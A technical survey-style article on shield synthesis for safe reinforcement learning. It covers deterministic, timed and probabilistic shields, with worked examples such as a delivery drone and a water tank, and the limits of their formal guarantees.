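# Shield synthesis for reinforcement learning: the work of Nils Jansen with Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem

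## What a shield is, and what the 2020 paper set out to do

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. Shield synthesis means computing such a program automatically from a model of the agent's environment and a safety rule written in a formal language. The technique comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with mathematical proofs about hardware and software. Researchers now apply it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

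Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem of Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria did much of this research with Nils Jansen, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and associate professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning*, which the three published with Florian Lorber in October 2020, surveys three kinds of shield. It appeared at ISoLA, a symposium on the applications of formal methods.

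### Reinforcement learning and the delivery drone

At each time step t, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, which may be negative. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum Σ γᵗrₜ and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At first the agent does not know where its actions lead, so it has to explore by trying actions with unknown results to find good ones.

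The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of the next states for every action, and the rewards. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM* (CACM), with a drone that delivers a package across a grid. The cells are the states, and the actions are north, east, south and west. A southwest wind makes the outcome of each move uncertain. Cells 5A and 5B hold a building. A drone that flies east from cell 4A, next to the building, hits it regardless of the wind. A drone that flies north from 4A reaches the free cell 4B with probability p and crashes into 5B with probability 1 − p.

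"Never hit a building" is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is also a safety property. So is "the drone reaches its target within 30 minutes", because a drone that hasn't arrived by then has already broken the rule. "The drone eventually reaches its target" is instead a liveness property, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet may still arrive later.

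Penalising every crash heavily cannot guarantee that the drone stays away from buildings. During training, the penalty comes only after a crash, so the agent has to crash to learn from it. After training, the agent still trades the penalty off against other rewards. Suppose a short route ends in a crash with probability q, a crash reduces the reward by c, and a safe detour reduces it by d. An agent that maximises its expected return takes the short route whenever qc < d. A designer can raise c, but has to guess a value large enough for every such route in an environment the agent has yet to explore.

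The simulations in the 2025 review support this. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone in a grid where the wind had a 5% chance of displacing it, and gave it a negative reward for violations. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a relatively high risk of hitting a building. In a second simulation, a penalised agent eventually learned to avoid another drone that was trying to ram it, but only after collisions during training.

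Other objections concern the rewards themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) point out that designers tune rewards to one environment, and that this tuning can cause side effects or hide bugs. They also cite a result that rewards cannot, in general, express all the rules that temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, can express. Another approach to safe reinforcement learning leaves the reward unchanged and adds a separate cost function as a constraint. Shielding intervenes later, when the agent is about to act.

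### Two demands on a shield

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) to guarantee a few critical properties of circuit designs too complex to verify. Model checking, which automatically checks a finished design against a formal rule, often fails on such designs because they have too many states. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design from its specification, but someone must first specify every aspect of the design, which can be as hard as building it. For a shield, only the critical rules need to be specified. The shield sits behind the design, reads its inputs and outputs, and corrects a wrong output in the same time step.

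Bloem and colleagues use the example of a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time. Both must have red if an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A circuit that always shows red to both roads obeys all three rules but is useless. They therefore require two things of a shield. The design and shield together must satisfy the rules whatever the design does (correctness), and the shield may change an output only when necessary and as little as possible (minimum interference).

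For the first two rules a shield that meets both demands fits into two lines of logic. Let p mean that an emergency vehicle is approaching, and let h and f mean that the controller wants green for the highway and for the farm road. The shield's corrected outputs are

h′ = ¬p ∧ h

f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f

The shield passes on the controller's green for the highway unless there is an emergency, and its green for the farm road unless there is an emergency or the highway already has green. Every permitted output passes through unchanged. The rule about switching is harder to enforce because the shield then needs memory. If the farm road has green and the controller wrongly outputs green for both roads, the shield can correct this to green for the farm road alone or red for both, but it cannot determine which the designers intended. Bloem and colleagues let the shield track both possibilities until later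 outputs rule one out, a policy they describe as "innocent until proved guilty". After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps in a row. A second violation during that recovery puts it into a fail-safe mode, in which it enforces the rules without keeping its changes small.

Shields mostly enforce safety properties rather than liveness properties because of minimum interference. As Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shield synthesis*, a shield that acts only when it must would never enforce a rule that something eventually happens, because the system might always fulfil the rule later.

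### From circuits to learning agents

A group at TU Graz, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Bremen adapted the shield idea from the hardware work to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety rule, both during and after learning. They considered two kinds of shield: one placed before the agent, which gives it a list of safe actions, and one placed after it, which corrects unsafe choices. Minimum interference now meant that the shield forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

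A shield has to rule out every action after which the environment could force a violation, however many steps later. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. To find those actions, the shield needs a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse model with finitely many states, even where the real environment has infinitely many, as long as the model errs on the side of caution. They compute the shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment.

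In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues credit the 2017 journal article *Shield synthesis* with introducing shields for reinforcement learning. *Shield synthesis* covers hardware and human operators of unmanned aircraft, and lists systems with learning algorithms among the directions for future research. The credit fits Alshiekh and colleagues much better. Their paper also appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, and the review dates the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to that year.

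The reviewers name Nathan Fulton and André Platzer, who developed a related method with a theorem prover independently of the Graz group. The reviewers also place shielding within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of a lower-level one.

Jansen and Sebastian Junges, then at RWTH Aachen University, joined this work with the 2018 paper on probabilistic shields, written with Könighofer, Bloem and Alexandru Serban. Junges had already worked on safety-constrained learning in MDPs, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss a paper he co-wrote as a similar framework for random environments. The 2018 paper addresses a weakness of the earlier shields. If the model contains no probabilities, every state is either safe or unsafe, and the agent may take no risk. In many settings that restricts exploration too much, and sometimes no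 policy can satisfy the rule. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute how likely each action is to lead to a safety violation and block those that are too dangerous. They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. A later version, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, appeared at CONCUR, a conference on the theory of concurrent systems.

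Lorber joined this research from Aalborg University in Denmark, through work on real time. The rules in the earlier papers count steps, not seconds, so a shield built from them cannot catch a missed deadline. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) built shields from timed automata, which are state diagrams with clocks, and used them to keep a platoon of simulated cars safe while a learning agent controlled it. They mention work with UPPAAL STRATEGO, a tool for computing and optimising strategies in timed systems, as an early combination of basic shielding with reinforcement learning.

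Author lists rarely show who did what. In the acknowledgments of the 2025 review, Bettina Könighofer and her colleagues credit some people who are not among its authors. They thank Chao Wang and Robert Könighofer, co-authors of the 2015 paper, for the inspiration and initial formulation of shields, Rüdiger Ehlers for his contributions to shields for reinforcement learning, and Ufuk Topcu for ideas. There is no comparable statement of what Jansen, Bloem and Bettina Könighofer each contributed. She completed her doctorate under Bloem in 2020, according to the biography for her July 2026 lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*.

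### The ISoLA survey

The 2020 survey brought these strands together in 17 pages. Könighofer and Bloem had worked on all three kinds of shield that it covers, Jansen on the probabilistic kind and Lorber on the timed kind. As its abstract sets out, *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* summarises how to compute each kind, where it applies, its advantages and disadvantages, and the experimental results. A different specification language goes with each:

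- Deterministic shields enforce rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to ordinary logic. The drone's rule becomes G ¬crash: at every step, no crash.
- Probabilistic shields start from probabilistic temporal logic, which puts a number on the risk. For an autonomous taxi, Jansen and colleagues suggest a rule that limits the probability of a collision to 0.5%.
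- Timed shields start from timed automata. One of the examples in Bloem and colleagues' paper on timed shields is a light that, once on, has to stay on for between one and five time units.

The choice of specification language determines what a user can require and what kind of guarantee the shield provides. The authors write in the abstract that a shield attached to a learning agent guarantees safety during learning and execution. This is correct for deterministic and timed shields if the model of the environment is accurate. The claim is too strong for probabilistic shields, which allow some risk by design.

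### The case for shielding

In the abstract of a talk at the University of Trento, *Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bloem asks of a reinforcement learning system, "Sure, it works great, but does it give you any ..." He answers that a shield can make a buggy system work correctly, and that if the bugs are few, the shielded system will behave much like the original.

Könighofer and colleagues make the same case at length in the 2025 review. Neural networks learn from large amounts of data and perform better than any other method, but they don't provide proofs. Formal methods do, but they handle much smaller problems. A shielded system therefore uses the network for performance and the shield for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car. Engineers can write down some of the rules in advance, such as staying in the lane, stopping at red lights and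 keeping to the speed limit. Learning is better suited to working out how to reach the destination quickly while driving as smoothly as a particular passenger likes.

The division also makes the proofs feasible. To find the best route for a taxi, a model must record which passengers are still waiting, and each possible pick-up point doubles the number of combinations. Avoiding collisions requires none of this information. In the experiments of Jansen and colleagues, the part of the model relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. The 2025 review reports that current methods can handle environments with up to billions of states and acknowledges that real applications may need far more.

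Relying on a model of the environment is probably a bigger difficulty than scale. Shielding avoids the need to verify the neural network, which nobody can do well, but somebody has to build the model. Könighofer and colleagues say plainly that the guarantee is always relative to that model. A shield can keep the drone out of every state marked "collision", but if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the drone fly into it. A shield also cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises a building.

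## Deterministic and timed shields: guarantees against every modelled behaviour

A deterministic shield is based on a model of the environment that lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. To compute the shield, a designer writes a safety rule in linear temporal logic. A program then turns the rule into an automaton, combines it with the model and solves the resulting game, in which the environment is the opponent.

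### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues work through these steps with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. An agent controls the inflow valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and has to learn how to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In linear temporal logic, the rule includes these formulas:

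G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The operator X means "at the next step", so the second line requires a valve that opens to stay open for two more seconds. A matching formula covers closing.

An automaton can check such a rule while the system runs. It has finitely many states, moves to a new state after each action and observation, and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule. For the valve, the states record the current setting and how much longer it has to last. Algorithms can build such an automaton for any safety property in linear temporal logic.

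Another automaton, the abstraction, models the environment. It allows every sequence of water levels that the flow rates permit and omits the heater's energy use, which does not affect safety. It includes everything the real tank can do and may also include behaviour the tank cannot produce.

The game runs the two automata side by side. In each round the environment picks an observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule's automaton enters its error state. For the water tank, this game has 602 states.

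### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The algorithm finds every state from which the environment can force a loss. It starts from the set of unsafe states, D₀, and enlarges it round by round:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action in s, some response of the environment leads into Dᵢ}

The algorithm stops when a round adds no states. Könighofer and colleagues call the added states dangerous because the agent hasn't yet violated the rule there but can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation. All remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, the shield allows exactly the actions after which every environment response leads to a state in the winning region. The computation takes time linear in the size of the game graph, so in practice that size is the limit.

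For the delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues remove the probabilities from the MDP and let the environment choose the wind. In the part of the game they draw, the drone chooses to fly north or east, and the environment can either let it fly that way or push it northeast. In cell 4A, the environment can push the drone into the building at 5B whichever direction it chooses, so the cell is dangerous even though a drone there has not hit anything yet.

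Suppose that the building fills column 5 from row A to row D and that the cells around it are free. The danger then spreads as follows:

| Round | Cells added | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | Either choice can end in column 5, inside the building |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | Either choice can end in 4A, 4B or 4C |
| 3 | 2A | Either choice can end in 3A or 3B |
| 4 | none | Every other free cell has a safe choice |

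In the worst case from 2A, the drone chooses north three times and the wind pushes it northeast each time, through 3B and 4C into 5D. In 1A, four columns from the building, the shield already blocks east because that move could end in 2A, but it still allows north.

The result depends on which actions the model contains. If the drone could also hover in place, unaffected by the wind, no free cell would be dangerous. The shield would then allow it to hover forever without delivering anything, because "eventually deliver the package" is a liveness property.

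The same calculation sets the water tank's limits. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later.

### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

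Safety follows by induction, because the agent starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and the region contains no unsafe state. The agent also never runs out of allowed actions, since the region excludes any state without a safe action.

To show that the shield is also maximally permissive, Alshiekh and colleagues take an arbitrary action that it blocks. After that action, the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. They then construct an MDP in which every response that the abstraction permits has a positive probability, so a violation also has a positive probability, whatever the agent does later. This MDP fits the abstraction, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the abstraction.

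This makes the shield the most permissive one for the abstraction, but it can still be much too strict for the real environment. It stops the valve from closing at 3 litres even if nobody is drawing water. It also ignores how likely events are. If the wind diverted 5% of moves, a drone that flew north from 2A would crash with a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The shield's calculation would be the same if the wind diverted half of all moves.

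### Rules about real time

Counting steps is enough for the valve if each step lasts exactly one second. Timed shields handle rules in which an action can come at any moment. Bloem and colleagues express these rules as timed automata, whose clocks take real values and all advance together. The states in the diagram of a timed automaton are called locations. A transition between locations can require a clock to be within some range, and can reset clocks to zero. A location can limit how long the system may stay there.

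The rule that a light stays on for between 1 and 5 time units needs one clock, x, which starts from zero when the light goes on. (While the light is off, it also has to blink at least once every 3 time units.) If the light is on, the safe choices are:

- before x = 1: wait
- from x = 1 until just before x = 5: wait or switch off
- at x = 5: switch off immediately

Waiting therefore counts as an action that can be safe or unsafe. A state of the game now consists of a location and the exact value of every clock, so there are infinitely many states. Solvers handle this by grouping clock values that satisfy the same constraints into "zones". Bloem and colleagues use Uppaal Tiga, a solver for timed games, to find a strategy that never reaches the error location. As in the untimed game, the states from which such a strategy exists form the winning region.

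Under real-time requirements, a shield cannot always avoid interfering with correct behaviour. Suppose a shield corrects the outputs of a light controller, and the light is still on when the clock x reaches 5, the last moment at which it may be switched off. The controller may be about to switch it off, but the shield cannot wait, so it switches the light off itself. Bloem and colleagues therefore guarantee that correct behaviour is left unchanged only for runs that never reach such a last moment.

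### Handing control back after a fault

Correcting one wrong output may not be enough, because a controller can have an internal state that the shield cannot observe. For example, if the controller tries to switch the light off after 0.4 time units, the shield keeps it on. The controller may then be in its "off" state, or it may have sent a stray signal and still be in its "on" state, perhaps with the wrong clock value. The shield may have to keep overriding the controller until their states match again.

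Bloem and colleagues offer two stronger guarantees for this situation: that control returns to the system eventually, or that it returns within T time units. Both require the designer to supply a set of fault models. Each model consists of two copies of the specification, one for behaviour before the fault and one for behaviour after it, joined by a single error. The error might put the system in the wrong location, reset a clock that should have kept running, fail to reset a clock, or swap the values of several clocks. After a fault, the shield discards any model that the system's later behaviour contradicts, much as the traffic-light shield did. It hands back control once the remaining models agree with the shield's own location and clock values.

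Sometimes this moment never comes. If a fault changes the value of a clock that the system never resets, the shield's value for that clock will differ from the system's forever. No shield can then guarantee recovery, although an ordinary timed shield can still enforce the rule.

It may be infeasible to compute a shield even when recovery is possible. Covering every fault of a given type requires exponentially many models. For example, a fault in a system with n clocks could reset any of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them. The game also has to run all the models in parallel, and Bloem and colleagues warn that the state space and synthesis time grow exponentially.

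The recovery guarantee also assumes a single, temporary fault, with correct behaviour before and after it. This suits a mature controller that rarely fails much better than a learning agent, which makes many wrong choices while it explores. However, an agent that chooses its action from the current state alone has no internal state to resynchronise. Bloem and colleagues used timed shields without a recovery guarantee in their experiment with learning agents on a platoon of cars.

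### How absolute is the guarantee?

Könighofer and colleagues call the guarantee of a deterministic shield "absolute", to distinguish it from a limit on risk. No sequence of events in the model can lead to a violation. In the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as a win for the agent if the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the theorem is that the agent never violates the rule unless the abstraction has failed first.

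Suppose that a worn valve lets in 3 litres per second instead of 2. The shield allows it to open at 93 litres, and after three seconds the tank overflows. The shield also doesn't become more careful after the water level rises in a way the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states in which the abstraction has failed into a single "paradise" state, where the agent has won for good, so a shield computed from their water-tank game would allow every action from then on.

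A perception error, such as a vision system missing a building, is harder to notice because nothing in the shield's input contradicts the model. The proof assumes that every observation is correct.

A designer can protect against some of these errors with a more cautious model. If the model assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would stop the valve from opening above 90 litres instead of 93. But each possibility added to the model gives the environment another move, and the agent may eventually have no safe action left. A drone that starts in 2A already has none. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone that cannot rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically enough. A model in which sensors can always fail is useless for the same reason.

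In response, they suggest lowering the safety requirements where possible, for example by accepting a small risk. They also recommend a fallback for an agent that still ends up outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available. Both measures are sensible, but neither restores the original guarantee.

Könighofer and colleagues also advise designers to model only the features that matter for safety, which leaves less to model correctly. This doesn't protect against hazards the designer has overlooked, and someone still has to judge which features are irrelevant. The model for a drone's shield can omit temperature if the safety rule covers only collisions, but temperature could matter if the rule also required the drone to land before its battery ran out.

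### Learning or correcting the model

When the environment is simulated, software can generate the model. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this directly from a simulated grid world, and the user never has to look at the model. In one example, the resulting shield allows no risk that an adversary will catch the agent. For a physical environment, researchers have to learn the model from data or correct it when it turns out to be wrong.

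*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) presents a method for correcting a specification when the environment breaks one of its assumptions. GR(1) is a restricted form of linear temporal logic in which synthesis is fast enough to repeat during operation. The method weakens the assumptions to permit what has just happened, while keeping as much of the original specification as possible and ensuring that some controller can still satisfy the new one. The guarantee then holds again, for a larger set of behaviours, but it did not cover the event that exposed the error.

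Learning a model from scratch raises a more basic problem, because a deterministic shield needs to know only which transitions are possible, but data cannot prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a transition may be missing from the data because it is rare. The common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If the minimum is 1%, the probability that 300 trials of an action all miss a particular possible outcome is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A deterministic shield built on such data would be safe with high confidence, not certainty, and only if the assumed minimum were correct.

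Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a probabilistic shield instead. They estimate a range for each transition probability and compute the shield for the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, the ranges all contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. If they do, every policy that the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation below the chosen limit. The shields kept it within that limit in the tests, while shields computed from single best estimates often failed to when data were limited. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. The samples, up to 20,000 for each action in each state, came from a simulator, so the guarantee does not cover data collection.

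*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise states that, for learned models in general, safety is provable only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, including Jansen, address safety while the agent collects the data. They assume that the possible transitions are known and estimate only the probabilities, recomputing the shield every 1,000 training episodes by default. Only one of their three estimation methods provides a statistical guarantee from finite data, and it is not the default. A cautious early shield can also block safe actions because the agent has never tried them, so the agent ignores the shield in 5% of steps and picks any action at random to gather the missing data. In most of the five test environments, this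 approach led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities, but it did not eliminate them.

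## Probabilistic shields: what a limit on risk does and does not guarantee

A deterministic shield has no safe action for a drone in cell 2A, even though the drone crashes only if the wind diverts it three times in a row. A probabilistic shield calculates how likely that is and lets the drone fly north if the risk is low enough.

### The risk of an action

In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if, after it, the minimal probability of reaching a bad state within a horizon of h steps is at most the risk threshold ε. "Minimal" means the calculation assumes the agent takes the safest available action at every later step.

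The calculation works backwards from the end of the horizon. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For a bad state, xₕ(s) is always 1. For every other state,

x₀(s) = 0

rₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

xₕ(s) = the smallest rₕ(s, a) among the actions available in s

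Here rₕ(s, a) is the risk of taking action a in state s, with a counted as the first of the h steps. The shield allows a if rₕ(s, a) ≤ ε. Computing time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The safety game has a similar recursion, but it uses the environment's worst response instead of averaging over all responses.

Suppose the wind diverts 5% of moves. A drone that flies north from cell 4A then hits the building at 5B with a probability of 0.05:

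r₁(4A, north) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

Over one step, a threshold of 0.05 admits this action and a threshold of 0.03 blocks it.

With a longer horizon, a shield can block more actions. In the earlier example, where the building fills column 5, a drone flying north from 4A faces the same risk again in 4B and 4C, so its risk over three steps is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. A threshold of 0.05 then blocks north as well as east, and the shield needs a fallback such as landing. From 2A, the three-step risk of flying north is only 1 in 8,000, so even a threshold of 0.001 allows it. With a threshold of zero and a long enough horizon, a probabilistic shield allows the same actions as a deterministic one.

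### Why the horizon is finite

An unlikely event becomes almost certain if the agent runs for long enough. Suppose an engine fails with a probability of 0.001 at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability of a failure is about 2% within 20 steps and 63% within 1,000 steps. Over an infinite horizon, it would be 100% for every action, so no threshold below 100% would allow any of them. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

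Jansen and colleagues give two more reasons for a finite horizon. Their model is an approximation learned from data, and its errors accumulate over longer horizons. A short horizon also reduces the number of states the calculation must cover.

But with a short horizon, a shield may not detect a danger until it is too late to avoid it. With a horizon of two steps, flying north from 2A seems to carry no risk, because a crash takes at least three steps.

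### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold can leave the agent without any allowed action. The δ-shield of Jansen and colleagues avoids this by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, it allows action a if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s

With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing; with δ = 0.5, it allows actions at most twice as risky as the safest one; and with δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has a move available. In the smallest Pac-Man maze, with one ghost, shields with a ten-step horizon raised the agent's win rate during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shielded agent won no games.

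A relative threshold does not limit absolute risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, a δ of 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.8. If the safest action carries no risk, the same shield blocks an action with a risk of one in a million.

### Computing the risk while the agent runs

Calculating the risk of every action in every state can take hours. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed calculating it while the agent runs, and only for states the agent may soon reach. A robot driving down a corridor, for example, has no decision to make until the next crossing, so the shield can use that time to analyse the choices there. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. Every calculation took less than a second for horizons of up to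 17 steps, whereas the offline shield of Jansen and colleagues had taken about six hours in a similar setting with a ten-step horizon. But the time grows exponentially with the horizon and has no guaranteed upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished.

### Four risks of 10%

The review's definition of a safe action limits the risk of each decision, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but it does not limit the risk of a whole run to ε. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which an agent makes four decisions in a row. Each time, action A is harmless, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk over the four steps must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once.

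Should the shield allow B at the second decision? The reviewers consider three options:

1. Allow B, because the agent can still meet the limit by choosing A from then on.
2. Allow B only if the agent did not take it at the first decision.
3. Never allow B.

They choose option 1. Under this rule the shield allows B at every step, because taking B once and only A afterwards always carries a risk of 0.1. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344, more than three times the limit.

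Earlier research on "permissive policies", which specify a set of allowed actions instead of a single one, takes option 2. The reviewers object that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they count past risks against the agent even if nothing went wrong. Option 3 works in this example, but in general it can block every action even when safe policies exist.

Jansen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a series of bad choices could violate the safety rule with high probability. They considered assuming the worst about the agent's later choices, but warned that this might leave the agent with no allowed action. In the four-step example, the shield would then block every action at the first decision, even A, because three later choices of B carry a total risk of 0.271.

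Option 1 makes sense if the designer cares about the risk from the present moment onwards, since the danger at B is over once the agent has survived it. But a company that has promised a crash risk of at most 10% per delivery cannot rely on Option 1, because it gives only a weak bound for a whole mission. An allowed action causes an immediate crash with probability at most ε, so an agent that always has an allowed action survives n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, this bound permits a total crash risk of up to 64%.

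### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Sebastian Junges, a co-author of both the CONCUR paper and the review, returned to this problem in May 2026 with Linus Heck and three researchers from Brno University of Technology. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, they define two guarantees that correspond to the original demands for correctness and minimum interference:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shield keeps the total probability of reaching a bad state, measured from the start, within the limit.
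- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes any of its choices.

If the limit on risk is zero, a deterministic shield provides both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can provide both.

Their example begins with a coin toss that sends the agent to a left or right state. In either state, the agent can choose a harmless action or a harmful one that certainly leads to a bad state. The risk limit is 0.5, so a policy may choose the harmful action in one state but not in both.

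Suppose some shield provides both guarantees. The agent lands on the left and chooses the harmful action.

- If the shield blocks this choice, it also interferes with a policy that is harmful on the left and harmless on the right. That policy has a total risk of 0.5, so the shield should have left it alone.
- If the shield allows the choice, it must block the harmful action on the right. Otherwise, a policy that is harmful on both sides would reach a bad state with certainty. But then the shield interferes with a policy that is harmful only on the right, which also has a total risk of 0.5.

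Either way, the shield breaks one of the guarantees. It observes only what the agent does after one outcome of the coin toss, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done after the other outcome.

The same argument works for other limits. For a limit of 0.1, for example, one can add a random first step that leads to the coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends the run safely. The total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when the risk from the coin toss onward is at most 0.5.

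Memory alone therefore cannot solve the problem when chance can send the agent down different paths. It would be enough in the four-step example, where only one path avoids the bad state and a record of past choices contains everything the shield needs.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that keep one guarantee and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield keeps strong permissiveness. It adds up the avoidable risk along the path that the agent has taken:

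incurred risk = Σ (probability of reaching the decision) × (risk of the choice − lowest possible risk there)

The shield allows choices until this sum exceeds the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start. The calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path not taken. In the coin-toss example, the harmful action on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the sum, so the shield allows it. It also allows the harmful action on the right for the same reason, so the total risk can reach 1. The shield intervenes only when no safe policy could have made the choices observed so far.

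The pessimistic shield has strong safety. It assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every path not taken, and lets the agent choose freely only after the agent's earlier choices have been safe enough to offset that assumed danger. In the coin-toss example, it blocks the harmful action after either outcome of the toss.

A saturated shield is a strongly safe shield that cannot allow any further policy without breaking the guarantee. There is usually more than one. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. A third lets the agent take it half the time on each side. The researchers prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one.

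They approximate saturated shields with data about the agent's behaviour. The offline version starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds each choice to the allowed set if even the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow stays within the risk limit. The order of the log matters because allowing a useless risk early can leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

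The online version needs no log. It updates the shield after each episode, so the shield may block a choice in one episode and allow it in the next. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. After the coin toss, the shield would allow the harmful action on whichever side the agent had landed. Könighofer's online shielding is a different technique, which saves computation but does not limit the total risk.

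### A test with a delivery drone

Heck and colleagues compared these shields in four simulated environments. In one of them, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding obstacles and other drones. A greedy agent, which ignored safety, had a 24% risk of reaching a bad state without a shield. The results for a limit of 20% were:

| Shield | Risk with shield | Share of actions allowed | Guarantees the limit? |
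|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (safest actions only) | 0% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% | Yes |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | Yes |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | about 100% | No |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | about 100% | No |

The additive δ-shield uses the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, while the original δ-shield uses the ratio. The additive version had practically no effect on the greedy agent. The original δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield, because the drone could always avoid all risk from the start. The offline shield used the whole risk limit and allowed more than three times as many actions as the classical shield.

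The advantage depends on the agent. For an agent that chose actions at random in the same environment, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of actions, no more than the classical shield. A random agent seldom repeats a long sequence of choices, so a log of past sequences probably helps little. A shield that used only the current state did better here, allowing 81.2% of actions with a risk of 2.7%. For a cautious agent, the additive δ-shield allowed almost all actions, and the risk was only 1.4%, well within the limit, because of the agent's own caution.

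These results also assume complete knowledge of the MDP. The agents followed fixed policies, so the test does not show how quickly the shields would adapt to an agent that is still learning.

### Making the agent budget its risk

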